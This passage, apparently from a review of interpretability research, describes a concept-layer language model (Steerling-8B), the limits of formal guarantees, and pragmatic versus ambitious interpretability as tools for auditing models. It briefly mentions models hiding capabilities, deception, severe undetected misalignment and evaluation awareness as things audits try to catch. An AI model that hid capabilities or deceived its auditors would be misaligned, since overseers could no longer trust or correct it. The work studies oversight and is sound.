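Some researchers would avoid these problems by designing models that people can understand. To test the common objection that such models perform worse, Madsen and colleagues trained language models with and without a layer of named concepts, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They used ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words. The concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and passed more of their predictions through the concept layer.

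The largest model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The developers produced the labels by extracting more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and training an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens.

The concept layer sits just before the final step, which gives every possible token a score. In simplified form, it writes the activation as a sum of concept directions vᵢ with strengths cᵢ, plus an unlabelled part u. If W_y is the list of weights for token y, the token's score is

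Σᵢ cᵢ (vᵢ · W_y) + u · W_y.

If "medicine" adds 2 to the score for "doctor", "hospitals" adds 0.5 and the unlabelled part adds 1.5, the total is 4. Removing "medicine" at that layer lowers the total to exactly 2. A developer can make this edit in the model itself, without training a dictionary or transcoder that may not match it.

The exact sum doesn't rule out leakage, and the unlabelled part can carry any kind of information. The concept layer makes up only about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the developers estimate that it would fall below 1% in the largest models. The layer therefore adds little computation, but most of the processing happens in an ordinary transformer before the concepts appear. An auditor can see that the "medicine" concept raised the score for "doctor", but not why that concept was active.

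A design like this is therefore most useful for explaining and correcting the last step of a prediction. It is unclear whether it would withstand a developer who wanted to mislead an auditor. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, but knew of no research that had tested such models in adversarial settings.

### Guarantees, useful tools and leads

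Others want formal guarantees, which are the right kind of evidence for an all-clear because a proof can cover inputs nobody has tried. But existing results fall far short of what a safety decision would need. Ladner and Althoff's certified bounds, for example, gave no guarantee for most of a GPT-2 dictionary's strongest features. A proof also covers only the statement someone has written down, and nobody has a mathematical definition of deception that applies to a large language model's activations.

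Barez and colleagues contrast two broad aims. In ambitious interpretability, researchers seek a complete account of a model's mechanisms. The best argument for this is that a partial account may leave out the part that matters, such as behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. In pragmatic interpretability, researchers judge tools by whether they help with measurable tasks that stand in for real safety problems. An imperfect tool that finds planted faults faster than reading transcripts does is useful to developers even without a complete theory.

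The pragmatic approach works well for debugging and monitoring, where developers can measure success directly. It is riskier when the practice task differs from the real one, as with the evaluation-awareness probe that had learned to recognise layout. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's own risks.

A more cautious position is to treat every readout as a lead and act on it only after confirming it by another method. This suits current tools best, since even a describer that gets most details wrong can point to a real fault. However, some claims about a model's internal state have no obvious behavioural test, and investigators would have to leave them unresolved unless an intervention could settle them.

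Developers also can't conclude from interpretability alone that a model is safe, so they need other grounds for releasing it. In its August report, Anthropic relies partly on such grounds, arguing that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities and that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe even if a model had severe undetected misalignment.
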